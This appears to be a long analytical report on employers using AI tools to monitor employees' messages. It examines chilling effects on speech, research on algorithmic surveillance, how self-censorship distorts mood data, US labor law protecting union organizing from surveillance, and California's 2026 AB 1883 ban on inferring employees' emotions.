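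Conformity is close to a chilling effect, so this is reasonable evidence that people talk differently when they expect others to read what they say. It is less useful for predicting the overall effect on someone like Dana. The public read what the committee said, and a member could improve their reputation with a well-prepared argument about inflation. Dana gains very little by preparing her Teams messages, and the person who sets her pay may read them.

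AI notetakers, which transcribe and summarize meetings, provide some newer evidence. Read AI, which sells a notetaker, analyzed 159,870 online and hybrid meetings and found that women spoke about 9% more than men, according to The Persistent's *When AI is Listening, Women Speak More*, whereas other studies have found that women normally speak 25% less. Fortune (2026) reports that non-managers spoke nearly as much as managers. Read AI concludes that AI notetakers eliminate lopsided conversations and self-censoring.

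The figures don't support the claim about self-censoring. The 25% baseline comes from other studies, not from the same teams' unrecorded meetings, and teams that choose to use a notetaker may differ from those that don't. Shares of speaking time can also become equal even when everyone speaks less. For example, a manager who used to talk for 20 minutes and an employee who used to talk for 10 might each talk for 8 with the notetaker on. Speaking time also doesn't measure whether anyone held back a criticism.

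The evidence that recording makes people say less is not much stronger. ASAE's *Global Effects of Recording Online Meetings* (2026) mentions qualitative studies that suggest a chilling effect. *Confluence for 5.8.26* (2026), a consultancy's newsletter, calls the research on transcription "emergent" but says it is pretty clear that recording makes people feel less safe to speak.

### A person or an algorithm

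Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, tested whether people respond differently to being monitored by an AI than by a person. In one experiment, 157 students met on Zoom in groups and thought up themes for a theme park. The researchers told some that an AI was monitoring and evaluating them, and told the others that a research assistant was. The "AI" was only a Zoom account named "AI Technology Feed". Three minutes in, the account or the assistant told each group that it was not producing enough ideas. Each student then had five minutes to think up attractions alone.

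Students who thought an AI was watching produced an average of 6.07 attractions, 27% fewer than the 8.37 from students with a human observer. When the researchers invited feedback on the study, 31% of the AI group criticized the monitoring, compared with 7% of the human-observer group.

Schlund and Zitek ran a second version in which both observers were Zoom accounts that sent written messages, because in the first version the human assistant had spoken to the students while the AI account had written to them. Among the 117 participants in the second version, those with the AI observer produced an average of 6.18 ideas, 20% fewer than the 7.74 produced by those with the human observer. Twelve percent of the participants with the AI observer criticized the monitoring, compared with none of those with the human observer.

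It is hard to call this a chilling effect. The students risked nothing by suggesting a roller coaster, so fear probably doesn't explain why they offered fewer ideas. Schlund and Zitek suggest that some were resisting the instruction to produce more. The increase in criticism also counts against a chilling effect, although it is easier to criticize an experiment than an employer. The experiments had no unmonitored group, so they can show a difference between the two observers but can't show whether either one makes people say less.

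Their explanation for the difference is still relevant to messages. People tend to believe that software cannot take context into account, so they may feel they have to act in ways it won't misread. Schlund and Zitek quote a student who took exams under automated monitoring: "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now". An employee with the same worry might stop using sarcasm. In the second version of the experiment, a reduced sense of autonomy statistically accounted for participants' extra criticism, but not for their having fewer ideas. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, a survey of 435 European crowdworkers, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) also argue that the loss of context affects whether people comply with algorithmic surveillance or resist it.

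This seems to contradict an idea that Raveendhran and Fast (2021) explore, that people find tracking less unpleasant when they believe no human is involved. Both could be right. If a program privately tells Dana that her emails sound abrupt, she avoids the embarrassment of hearing it from a person. She would still face that embarrassment if the program flagged her emails for a reviewer, and she may also doubt that it understood them.

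### Stress, satisfaction and broken rules

There is much more research on electronic monitoring in general, but most of it measures something other than speech. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 independent samples. The table gives correlations with monitoring. Counterproductive behavior includes acts such as wasting company resources or humiliating coworkers.

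| Outcome | All studies | Laboratory | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.13 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Counterproductive behavior | 0.09 | too few studies | not separated |

These effects are small. A correlation of −0.10 means that monitoring accounts for about 1% of the variation in job satisfaction (0.10² = 0.01). The average correlation with performance is indistinguishable from zero, so these results don't support monitoring staff to get more work out of them.

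The averages hide some larger differences. Monitoring's correlation with stress was 0.27 where the system gave employees feedback and −0.02 where it did not. Its correlation with satisfaction was −0.25 where employees had performance targets and −0.08 where they did not. Stress appeared in the field but not in the laboratory, which makes sense given that one laboratory experiment had undergraduates, who had no job to lose, put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Most field studies were not experiments, though, so some of the correlation could arise because stressful workplaces monitor more.

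Ravid, White and colleagues (2020) found in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* that workers had more positive attitudes when employers monitored more openly and less invasively. Monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with better performance.

All this supports the idea that employees experience monitoring as a burden, but it can't show that they say less, because someone under more stress may complain more. Half of the studies that Siegel and his co-authors included also date from 2009 or earlier, and field research has concentrated on call centers. *Monitoring what and how* (Jeske and Santuzzi, 2015) is slightly more relevant to employee messages. In its survey of 190 student workers, close monitoring, which included recording chats and phone calls, was associated with lower job satisfaction and weaker commitment to the employer.

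Monitoring may not deter the misconduct that employers have in mind. In two studies, Chase Thiel of the University of Wyoming and his co-authors found that monitored employees were substantially more likely to break rules, for instance by cheating on a test, stealing equipment or deliberately working slowly, according to downes.ca's *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*. The researchers' explanation is that people feel less responsible for their conduct when they are being watched. Thiel told BRINK News that his definition of deviance ranges from sabotage and theft to being late.

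The correlation of 0.09 in the table fits this finding but suggests a much weaker effect on average. Employers may also monitor more closely where staff already break rules, which would produce a correlation even if monitoring didn't change anyone's behavior.

### What workers report

Interviews give more direct evidence of the chilling effect, because people can describe what they held back. In *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 American workers, six of whom knew that their employer had used software to infer their emotions. One was a teacher whose employer analyzed her voice and face while she taught remotely. She disagreed with an automated lesson plan and did not want her employer to know, so she controlled her expressions and lowered her voice.

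This is a fairly clear case of someone hiding a lawful opinion because of software, but it is one person's account. The software analyzed her voice and face, which are harder to control than an email because a writer has time to reread a sentence and delete it.

In *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues analyzed written answers from 395 American adults about how emotion AI would affect them at work. Thirty people (7.6%) expected to change their behavior or feelings to suit the software. Fourteen (3.5%) said they would refuse it, for example by quitting or turning down a job. One participant said she would no longer be able to roll her eyes at her supervisor. Another, who is disabled, expected to spend "a massive amount of energy masking", even when alone in the office.

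The questions were open-ended and asked about benefits and concerns, so 7.6% is the share of participants who brought up conforming without a prompt. More might have agreed if the researchers had suggested it. The percentages could also be too high, because they reflect stated intentions rather than observed behavior. Corvite and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to know what participants would actually do, and point out that many workers cannot afford to quit.

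### Why Dana might delete the joke

The argument for a chilling effect has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Employees know or suspect that their employer analyzes their messages.
2. They think that a message could cost them something.
3. Sending the message is worth less to them than the cost they expect.
4. So they don't send it.

If *p* is the chance that a message gets Dana into trouble, *c* is what the trouble would cost her and *v* is what sending the message is worth to her, she withholds it when

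*pc* > *v*.

Suppose Dana, whose messages are monitored, sees a 2% chance that a negative message will cost her a $1,000 raise, for an expected cost of $20. She wouldn't send a joke that is worth $1 to her, or a warning that the new invoicing system overcharges customers if it would save the company $50,000 but give her only $10 worth of satisfaction. She would still write to ask about $3,000 missing from her bonus. Monitoring therefore tends to deter messages that mostly benefit other people, including the employer.

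Monitoring can't make employees say less unless they know about it or suspect it. Only a handful of American states require employers to disclose electronic monitoring, according to Tech Brew, and many workers do not know whether their employer does it. But an employee who wrongly believes that her boss reads everything may hold back as much as one whose boss does.

The second has better support. In a 2023 survey that the AI Now Institute cites, more than 56% of employees felt anxious about being watched and 43% called it a violation of trust. The unproven claim that Meta used messages to choose whom to lay off gives employees elsewhere a reason to worry. Employees also had reasons to keep quiet before any software read their messages. *Empowered to Break the Silence* describes research in which people who spoke up were seen as hostile or received worse performance appraisals. Monitoring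 makes it more likely that a message reaches someone who would hold it against the sender.

In a Qualtrics survey reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), however, 43% of employees said they would probably or definitely let their company have their work messages and email. The question described sharing as voluntary and as a way to fix problems at work, so the result is weak evidence of how people would react to compulsory monitoring that affects their pay.

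Whether the third premise holds depends on what the message is about and how angry the employee is. Monitoring can itself make people angry enough to speak, as it seems to have done for some of Schlund and Zitek's students. An employee who fears losing her job over a message about joining a union has a higher *c*, but may also have a higher *v*.

Even when all three premises hold, Dana can still share the joke by calling or texting from her own phone. She can also rewrite it as "Looking forward to hearing more about the new structure." The rewritten message hides what she wanted to say, and a message count would not show the change.

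On this evidence, employees seem likely to criticize management less when they believe someone could trace the criticism to them. Nobody appears to have a good estimate of how much less.

### Disclosure and group averages

Granger, the Qualtrics psychologist, would reply that employers can avoid the problem if they explain what they collect and report it only for groups. But disclosure makes every employee aware of the monitoring, so an honest announcement could silence people who had never thought about it. It could also reassure those who had imagined something worse. Ravid and his co-authors' finding about openness concerns attitudes, and an employee can approve of a policy and still write more carefully because of it.

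Reporting results only as group averages makes speaking openly seem less risky, provided employees trust that the grouping protects them. Dana would have to trust that nobody will subtract one average from another to single her out, and that her employer won't search the same archive for names next year. She might still keep quiet to protect her department if she expects executives to cut the one with the worst score.

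The stated purpose of monitoring may matter more than whether a person or an algorithm does it. In another of Schlund and Zitek's experiments, 814 people imagined a telephone sales job in which an algorithm or a person analyzed a sample of their calls. When the algorithm evaluated their performance, their average intention to quit was 5.20. When it only gave them feedback to help them improve, the average was 4.34. The difference between the algorithm and the person was smaller, and it was no longer significant when the purpose was to help. But the participants were imagining the job and took the stated purpose as true, and real employees may not believe what they are told about it.

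Even when employers ask for consent, employees may not feel free to refuse. One worker in a study by Roemmich and her co-authors said that his call center had asked staff to sign a form allowing camera tracking, and that everyone felt obliged to sign to keep their jobs.

### When monitoring helps someone speak

A different objection is that monitoring protects people. *Should Employers Monitor Employees' Messages?* (Collins and Mochnacz, 2024), a pair of opposing essays for SHRM, includes the argument that monitoring can be essential to a safe and productive workplace. A record can help a target of abuse. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) describes an American case in which an AI notetaker recorded and circulated allegedly discriminatory remarks made after a participant left the meeting. Without the recording, that participant might never have known about them.

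Monitoring could even increase total lawful speech. If a colleague mocks Priya whenever she posts in the engineering channel, she may stop posting. If software detects the mockery and a manager stops it, she could start posting again. A study that counted only the messages the colleague stopped sending would miss the ones Priya resumed sending.

But employees who are being harassed also want privacy. A woman may want to write "He did it again" to a friend at work before she has decided whether to complain, and she may not if she expects someone in human resources to see it. An employer can preserve messages and search them after a complaint without scoring every employee's mood. This would miss victims who never complain, which is the best argument for scanning for abuse in advance, but it doesn't justify using the same scan to find out who dislikes a reorganization.

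### What silence does to the data

Granger calls passively collected data an "incredibly rich source of how people really feel", provided employers are open about it, according to Human Resources Director. But employees who know about the collection can change what they write, so what managers learn may be misleading. The essay against monitoring in Collins and Mochnacz goes too far in predicting that managers "will learn nothing about what's going on with the workforce", since people still have to discuss their work.

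Suppose a mood chart shows the share of employees who write something negative. If *u* is the share who are unhappy and *s* is the share of unhappy people who write about it, the chart shows *us*, assuming that contented people write nothing negative. Two departments might look like this:

| Department | Unhappy (*u*) | Write about it (*s*) | Chart shows (*us*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 30% | 60% | 18% |
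| Sales | 60% | 20% | 12% |

Sales has twice as many unhappy people, but they are afraid of their manager, so the chart makes it look like the happier department. An employer that rewarded managers for good scores would reward the Sales manager for results produced by fear.

The same thing can happen over time. If *s* in support falls from 60% to 20% when the company announces the tool, the chart drops from 18% to 6% although nobody's mood has improved. The employer could mistake the drop for evidence that the tool works. A better language model would not correct the error, because the missing messages were never in the archive. Reworked makes a similar point about meeting transcripts, which do not record what people softened or deliberately left unsaid.

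Attrition tools can also miss more job seekers once employees know about them. Suppose 40 of every 100 job seekers used to mention an interview on Teams, but only five do once they know about the software. A tool that spots every such mention now finds 5% of job seekers, while the vendor's test on older messages still gives 40%. The five it finds are also unusual, because they didn't hear about the software, forgot about it or don't care who knows.

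An employer can estimate *s* if it has a survey that employees trust to be anonymous. If the survey shows that 60% of the sales team is unhappy and the chart shows 12%, then *s* is about 12/60, or 20%. But the employer then already has the figure it wanted from the chart.

If self-censorship makes the content of messages less useful for forecasting, employers might collect more metadata instead, which is harder for employees to censor. Dana can delete a joke without affecting her work, but she can't stop emailing the people who approve her invoices.

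## Surveillance of organizing and United States labor law

A union campaign usually starts with a few employees asking colleagues whether they share a complaint, and it can collapse if the employer identifies them early by reading their messages. American law shields many of these conversations from retaliation as "protected activity", which is joint action by employees over pay or working conditions, including organizing a union.

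### Why the first few people matter

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described a simple model of such situations in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before that person will. Suppose 100 workers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, up to 99. The worker with a threshold of 0 joins first, then the worker with a threshold of 1 joins, and so on until all 100 have joined.

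If the worker whose threshold is 1 is removed, the first worker still joins, but the other 98 are each waiting for at least two people to join. The campaign therefore ends with one member, even though those 98 are as willing to join as they were before.

If *F*(*r*) is the number of workers whose threshold is *r* or lower, and *r* people have joined so far, then *F*(*r*) people will have joined at the next step. The campaign stops growing when

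*F*(*r*) = *r*.

With all 100 workers, *F*(*r*) is one more than *r* until everyone has joined. Without the worker whose threshold is 1, *F*(1) = 1 and the campaign stops growing at one person. In general, removing the worker with threshold *k* leaves a campaign of *k* people. An employer that dismissed one worker at random would reduce the final membership to 49.5 on average, but an employer that knew whom to dismiss could reduce it to zero. A union generally needs signatures from 30% of the workers to get an election, so in this example losing any one of the first 30 people would prevent an election.

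Fear can have the same effect without any dismissals. If monitoring makes every worker except the first wait for one more colleague to join, the thresholds become 0, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, and again only one person joins.

This example is unusually fragile because each threshold belongs to exactly one worker. If there were two workers at every threshold, losing one would not stop the others from joining. The model also assumes that workers can see how many others have joined, give every colleague equal weight and never change their thresholds. Real workers care more about what their friends do, and many sign union cards privately. They can also decide to join sooner because a good organizer persuades them or a colleague's unfair dismissal angers them. The model therefore can't predict how often surveillance defeats a campaign, but it explains why an employer opposed to unions would want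 to identify the earliest supporters.

### What employers have planned, used and been caught doing

Two of the best-known tools for filtering employee chat were only proposals when reporters learned of them. In June 2020, The Intercept reported that Facebook had presented a feature for Workplace, its chat product for employers, that would let administrators block topics, and had given "unionize" as an example. Facebook said the example was a mistake and that it had no plans to release the feature. In April 2022, The Intercept reported that Amazon was planning an internal messaging app with a filter for words such as "union" and "pay raise". Amazon said it had not approved the program and might never launch it.

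Both filters would have blocked words, which can damage a campaign even if the employer never looks up who typed them. Workers who cannot see how many colleagues support a union may never learn that support has reached what Granovetter calls their threshold, the number of others who must join before they will.

The grocery chain Whole Foods used a map that scored its stores on their risk of unionizing, according to internal documents described by Business Insider in April 2020. The score combined more than two dozen measures, including turnover, racial diversity, distance from a union office and employees' answers to internal surveys. The map gave aggregate scores for stores and named no employees. The reporting did not show that Whole Foods analyzed staff messages for the map, or that it punished anyone because of a store's score.

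The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces labor law at most private employers, has found illegal surveillance in several cases involving technology simpler than language models. Jennifer Abruzzo, then its general counsel, cited some of them in *Electronic Monitoring and Algorithmic Management of Employees* (2022). AdvancePierre Foods reviewed footage from a break-room camera to watch employees hand out union literature, and the National Captioning Institute deliberately monitored the Facebook posts of employees who supported a union.

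Retaliation requires separate proof. Abruzzo also cited Roemer Industries, where the Board found that the company had dismissed a union supporter and falsely blamed inefficiency. But suspicious circumstances are not always enough to prove retaliation. Tesla fired dozens of workers at its plant in Buffalo, New York, around the time that a union drive became public in February 2023, but said it had selected them before the announcement, through routine performance reviews. The NLRB's regional office dismissed the retaliation claim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. labor board dismisses claim Tesla fired dozens in retaliation* (2023).

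There appears to be no public case of an employer using a language model to find union organizers. This is only weak evidence that none has done it, because employees would not notice a search of the company's own message archive. Whole Foods' map of stores at risk of unionizing became public only because someone gave the documents to a reporter.

### What the National Labor Relations Act protects

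Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives employees the right to form unions, bargain collectively and act together for "mutual aid or protection". Section 8(a)(1) makes it illegal for an employer to interfere with, restrain or coerce employees who exercise those rights. Section 8(a)(3) prohibits an employer from discriminating against employees to discourage union membership.

Employees have these rights even if they have no union and no plan to start one. Foley & Lardner's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Upholds Employee Speech Amid Stalled NLRB* lists conversations between coworkers about pay, hours, staffing or safety, including those on social media, as standard examples of protected activity. If Priya, the engineer, writes to two teammates, "Should the three of us ask for on-call pay?", the law almost certainly protects her. Dana's joke about the reorganization is a weaker case,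 because the Act protects joint action and she may only be grumbling. Marcus, the sales manager, probably has no protection, because the Act excludes supervisors.

An employer can break the law by watching protected activity or by giving employees the impression that it is watching. The Board asks whether reasonable employees would assume from what the employer said that it had placed their union activities under surveillance. Abruzzo cited Mek Arden, a company that told employees its voice-activated security cameras were monitoring union activity. So a manager who tells an employee, "I hear your group chat has been busy with union talk," may break the law even if the employer has never read the chat.

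In *Caesars Entertainment* (2019), the NLRB held that employees have no right to use an employer's equipment for protected activity, except in rare cases where company email is their only reasonable way to communicate. The decision overturned *Purple Communications* (2014), under which employees who used company email for work could usually also use it for protected activity outside working time. *Caesars* concerned a Las Vegas casino that banned "non-business information" from its computers. The casino's roughly 3,000 employees all worked at one site, with a cafeteria and break rooms where they could talk. A fully remote team whose members don't know each other's personal contact details might qualify for the exception.

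An employer can therefore ban all personal messages on Teams, but it may not single out union messages. The NLRB's *Board Restores Employers’ Right to Restrict Use of Email*, which announced the 2019 decision, includes this condition. If Dana's employer ignores hundreds of messages about football but uses its software to enforce the ban only against people discussing a union, it is probably discriminating.

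In its 2014 decision, the NLRB also addressed monitoring, drawing on much older cases about managers who watch public union activity. It said that an employer could monitor email for legitimate reasons, and tell employees so, provided it did nothing "out of the ordinary", such as increasing monitoring during a union campaign or focusing on union activists. The 2019 reversal concerned employees' right to use the email system, so the older rule against unusual monitoring still seems to apply.

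That rule fits private chat poorly. Its reasoning is that people who organize openly, for instance by handing out leaflets at the gate, can't object when a manager sees them. A direct message between two colleagues is more like a private conversation in the break room. But the message is on the employer's server, and if software reads every message every day, that monitoring is ordinary for that workplace.

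### A keyword, a mood chart and a question

An employer is probably breaking the law if it adds "union" to its list of alert words a week after union leaflets appear in the cafeteria, because it is responding to protected activity by monitoring that activity more closely. A bank that has used the same alert for years to route messages about credit unions has a much better defense, but it would lose that defense if someone in human resources started collecting the alerts about labor unions.

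The alert would also miss a message like "Coffee Thursday? Only bring people you trust." A language model could catch it, but an employer that used one to look for such messages would be as clearly in the wrong as one that searched for the word.

The mood chart is a harder case. Suppose the company has published the same chart for every department for two years, and the score for logistics falls just as workers there start to discuss a union. Displaying the chart is probably legal, since the employer has changed nothing and the chart identifies no one. But executives may learn from it where to look, much as they could from Whole Foods' map. If a manager who suspects a union then searches the department's messages to see who is involved, the employer is using existing technology to discover protected activity, which Abruzzo described as a well-established violation.

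The employer could also respond to the chart by raising pay in logistics. The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Exchange Parts* (1964) that employers may not grant benefits in order to defeat a union. But an employer that raised pay because the chart showed unhappy workers could truthfully say so, and a prosecutor would have to show that the employer knew about the organizing.

Suppose a manager asks a language model, "Which engineers do the others listen to, and which of those are unhappy?" The model names Priya and quotes three of her messages. The manager doesn't mention unions and may only want to keep a valuable engineer from resigning. But respected employees with a grievance are also the people most likely to lead a union campaign, so an employer that wanted to prevent one could use the same answer.

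The law treats these two managers differently because of their purposes, which are hard to prove. The timing of the question and what happened to Priya afterward would matter. The software may also have recorded who asked the question and when, as Microsoft's Copilot does with prompts. That record could be better evidence than a manager's memory, unless the manager knew about it and avoided typing the word "union".

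Priya might not have done anything protected when the model names her. The Board dealt with a similar problem in a 2011 case involving Parexel International, when it found that the company had illegally dismissed an employee as a "preemptive strike" to stop her coworkers from discussing their pay. Abruzzo also considered it illegal to isolate discontented employees to prevent them from organizing, or to give employees personality tests designed to reveal how likely they are to want a union. An employer with a language model could try to infer the same thing from old messages without questioning anyone, so Priya would have no test to object to. California and, for platform workers, the European Union have rules on predicting whether workers will exercise their rights.

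### The test that Abruzzo proposed

Abruzzo thought that existing law did not go far enough. In her memo, known as GC 23-02 and issued on October 31, 2022, she told the agency's regional offices that she would ask the Board to adopt a new test:

1. The employer presumptively breaks the law if its surveillance and management practices, taken together, would tend to stop a reasonable employee from engaging in protected activity.
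2. The employer can answer by showing that the practices are narrowly tailored to a legitimate business need, meaning that it could not meet the need in a way less damaging to employees' rights.
3. If it does, the Board weighs that need against the employees' rights.
4. If the employer's need is greater, it may continue, but it must tell employees what technology it uses, why, and what it does with the information. It can keep the technology secret only in special circumstances.

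This test would have mattered most for the mood chart and the manager's question. A prosecutor would no longer have needed to prove that the employer was looking for a union, only that its practices as a whole would deter a reasonable employee. The employer would then have had to explain why it could not learn about morale from an anonymous survey, and many employers would have struggled to do so. Priya would also have learned from the disclosure step that such questions were possible, although this might have made her more guarded.

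The memo set out the position of the agency's chief prosecutor and did not bind the Board, which never adopted the test. William Cowen, the acting general counsel after the change of administration, withdrew it along with more than two dozen others on February 14, 2025, in *Rescission of Certain General Counsel Memoranda* (Cowen, 2025). He explained that the backlog of cases had become unsustainable and that "if we attempt to accomplish everything, we risk accomplishing nothing."

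The withdrawal ended the effort to get the new test adopted. It did not change the Board decisions that Abruzzo had cited, so it remains illegal to search camera footage or chat messages to find union supporters. A reporting duty she mentioned comes from a different statute, which generally requires employers to report to the Department of Labor what they spend on surveillance to learn about employees' or unions' activities in connection with a labor dispute.

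### The Tesla decision

The NLRB's regional office dismissed the retaliation claim in the Buffalo case, but the case continued because the office thought one of Tesla's workplace rules was illegal. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Ban on Tech Use at Work Is Illegal, NLRB Official Says* (2024), the rule barred employees from recording, using email, storing and sharing information, or creating distribution lists, except for work. Distribution lists help organizers reach many coworkers at once. The regional director alleged that Tesla had used the rule to discourage employees from joining a union.

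An administrative law judge found Tesla's workplace technology rule legal in October 2024 (Banks, 2024, *Tesla's Workplace Tech Rules Are Lawful, NLRB Judge Says*). Abruzzo's office challenged the decision, but the general counsel's side withdrew the challenge in September 2025, according to the NLRB's docket for *Tesla, Inc* (2023). On October 28, 2026, the Board also ruled for Tesla. It applied a 2019 precedent that the former general counsel had wanted it to reconsider, according to Law360's *NLRB Backs Tesla In Workplace Tech Rule Row*. The precedent is probably *Caesars Entertainment*.

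The only allegation on the docket concerns coercive rules, so the Board was deciding how employees may use Tesla's technology and did not address what Tesla may do with their messages. But a valid work-only rule gives an employer an everyday reason to scan for personal messages, and an organizer who writes to coworkers on the company's system is breaking that rule.

The timing of a rule can still make it illegal. In a separate case about Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, the NLRB (2021) found that the company had restricted use of a software program in response to protected activity. The full Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the Board's order in 2024.

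The process is also slow. In the Buffalo case, the union filed its charge in February 2023 and waited more than three and a half years for the Board's decision. Even if the union had won, the remedy could have been small. In *Purple Communications*, the Board sent the dispute back to a judge and said that if the company's email policy was illegal, the company would only have to withdraw it and notify employees. A notice posted three years later will rarely revive a campaign that depended on a few early supporters.

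### The current general counsel's priorities

On August 26, 2026, after the Senate confirmed a third Republican member of the Board, the current general counsel, Crystal Carey, published a list of precedents she wants changed. None of the items described in *NLRB General Counsel Issues Memorandum Asking Board to Overturn Biden-Era Precedent* (Baisden, Primm and Veneman, 2026) concerns electronic surveillance. Carey did not tell regional staff to send cases raising the listed issues to her, according to Law360's *NLRB Top Cop Announces 13 Precedents She Hopes To Shift*.

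Several of the changes would still affect employees whose messages an employer analyzes. Carey wants to overturn the Board's 2023 *Stericycle* decision, under which a workplace rule is presumptively illegal if it tends to discourage employees from exercising their rights. That standard resembles Abruzzo's surveillance test and may be the best available argument against a broadly worded monitoring policy. Carey also plans to ask the Board to revisit how it decides whether employees are acting together, which could make it harder to protect a message like Priya's. She also supports a standard that would make it easier for employers with a union contract to change working conditions without bargaining. That could affect monitoring because unionized employers, including Anheuser-Busch in a 2004 case, have had to bargain before installing surveillance cameras.

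In September 2026, the National Labor Relations Board dropped a set of tests that gave workers some leeway for outbursts during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. If a toxicity filter flags a chat message in which a worker swears at her manager about unpaid overtime, her employer may now find it easier to discipline her for the swearing. How much easier is uncertain because the Board relied partly on procedural grounds, according to Law360's *Trump NLRB's Unique 1st Policy Reversal Leaves Questions*.

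Carey's other priority is reducing the backlog. Baisden and colleagues report that the number of cases awaiting a decision in regional offices has fallen by half since she took office. Faster decisions would help organizers if the agency still investigates their complaints properly, but her critics doubt that it does. Boyle (2026), in *Trump’s NLRB Doesn’t Want to Investigate Worker Complaints*, argues that the agency has made it harder to submit complaints when it should have asked for more staff. House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats (2026) criticized her office for offering Amazon a settlement over the union's objections. An agency with few investigators is poorly suited to policing hidden surveillance, because workers who suspect it usually can't supply the evidence themselves.

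### Employers' case for monitoring

Employers have good reasons unrelated to unions to scan messages. A company can be liable for failing to deal with harassment, and a filter that looks for threats or slurs has to process every message, including those about organizing. In 2014 the Board named preventing harassment as a legitimate reason to monitor email. Abruzzo also acknowledged that employers may have legitimate reasons for electronic monitoring.

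Security is an even harder problem, because an organizer and a data thief can do the same things. Suppose Priya exports the staff directory and emails 300 coworkers from a new personal account. A sensible security team would investigate, since phishing attacks often look like this. A law that made the team ignore anything that might be organizing would also help real attackers.

Employers also object to a rule that depends on their motives. In *Purple Communications*, the company and several of its supporters argued that ordinary monitoring could expose employers to accusations of illegal surveillance. The Board thought its existing standards could handle such claims, but Epstein Becker Green predicted burdens for employers in *NLRB Holds Employees Have the Right to Use Company Email Systems*. The concern is reasonable, because an employer that installs a harassment filter in March and learns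 of a union campaign in April may have to prove that the timing was a coincidence.

A similar dispute concerns confidentiality in workplace investigations, such as those that follow an alert. NLRB prosecutors want the Board to be more lenient toward rules that require it. Employers say they need such rules to investigate serious misconduct promptly, while union advocates fear the secrecy could hide threats against union supporters, according to Law360's *Proposed NLRB Shift Could Allow More Secrecy In Probes*.

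These arguments support looking for threats, abuse and suspicious file transfers, but not asking which respected engineers are unhappy, and they don't require sending everything the software finds to management. Abruzzo said one safeguard she would consider was a limit on who may see information from surveillance. With such a limit, a security analyst who discovers that Priya's 300 emails were invitations to a union meeting could close the alert without telling her manager.

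## California's 2026 laws and other limits in the United States

Federal labor law can stop an employer from searching its chat archive for union supporters, but not from scoring employees' moods. A California law, AB 1883, will restrict mood scores from January 1, 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, together with SB 947, which limits how employers use automated systems to discipline and dismiss people.

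### What AB 1883 bans

The signed text of California's *AB 1883* (GovBuddy, 2026) bars employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state". It also bars them from using such tools to collect neural data, such as brain activity measured by a headset.

The law defines a surveillance tool as anything that collects employees' data, "communications", biometrics or behavior by means other than a person's direct observation. Software connected to Teams or Slack fits this definition. The law protects all employees, including managers like Marcus, who lack federal organizing rights. It does not protect independent contractors. It applies to state and local governments as well as private companies, but exempts some aircraft, defense and national security work.

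Most monitoring remains legal. Dana's employer can still read her email, count her messages or search them for trade secrets.

### How the drafts changed

Early drafts probably did not cover written messages at all. The March version banned "emotion recognition technology", which it defined as AI that analyzes "biometric data and physical state", according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *AB 1883* (2026). Its examples were facial expressions, vocal intonation, gait, heart rate and skin conductance, and Dana's typed joke contains none of these. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) collects the later drafts:

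| Amended in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|
| April 13 | Drops the biometric definition and bans inferences about emotional state by any method |
| July 2 | Drops the ban on inferring protected activity and loosens the safety exception |
| August 13 | Removes workers' right to sue and the coverage of contractors |
| August 21 | Bans using a tool "for" inferring emotion, where the July draft banned tools "capable of" it |

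Legislators may not have intended the ban on emotion recognition to cover text. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026) described the April amendments as narrowing the bill to prohibit particular practices rather than whole technologies. In August, legislative staff still used biometric examples of emotion recognition, such as Verint's software for monitoring call center workers' tone of voice. An employer could use this history to argue that the ban covers only faces, voices and bodies. The argument looks weak because the signed text includes communications and, unlike the European Union's ban, is not limited to biometric data. Local governments had also warned legislators that the definition of a surveillance tool included Teams and Slack.

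The ban that legislators dropped in July would have stopped employers from using surveillance tools to infer who was engaging in protected activity. The bill's author, Assembly member Isaac Bryan, gave three examples of what the ban was meant to prevent: Whole Foods' map of stores at risk of unionizing, a system Google reportedly had that alerted managers to meetings with 100 or more employees, and a "union vulnerability index" that the survey company Perceptyx said it could create. AB 1883 as signed does not prohibit these tools, because none of them has to infer anyone's emotions. A Senate analysis from August 24 still quoted Bryan saying that the bill covered "the likelihood of unionizing", more than seven weeks after legislators had removed that provision.

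Business groups had objected that companies store and scan all their email, including messages about protected activity, for security. This objection was fair to the March draft, which covered tools that "identify" workers engaged in such activity. It was less convincing after an April change limited the ban to inferring that information, since a server can store a message without inferring anything from it.

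The August 21 change matters most for language models. Almost any current model can guess whether a writer is upset, so the July wording could have outlawed a compliance tool or notetaker built on one, regardless of how the employer used it. Under the signed wording, whether the tool is legal depends on what the employer uses it for.

### Testing the ban on four results

No court has interpreted the ban, which is not yet in force.

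A mood score attached to a named employee, such as "Dana: 22 out of 100", is the clearest violation. The vendor could rename the score "negative language" and argue that it describes Dana's messages, not her feelings. That argument might work for an employer that checks only how support agents' replies sound to customers, but it is unlikely to work if a manager opens Dana's page to find out whether she is unhappy. Showing that the score is unreliable would not help either, because even an incorrect inference about her emotions counts.

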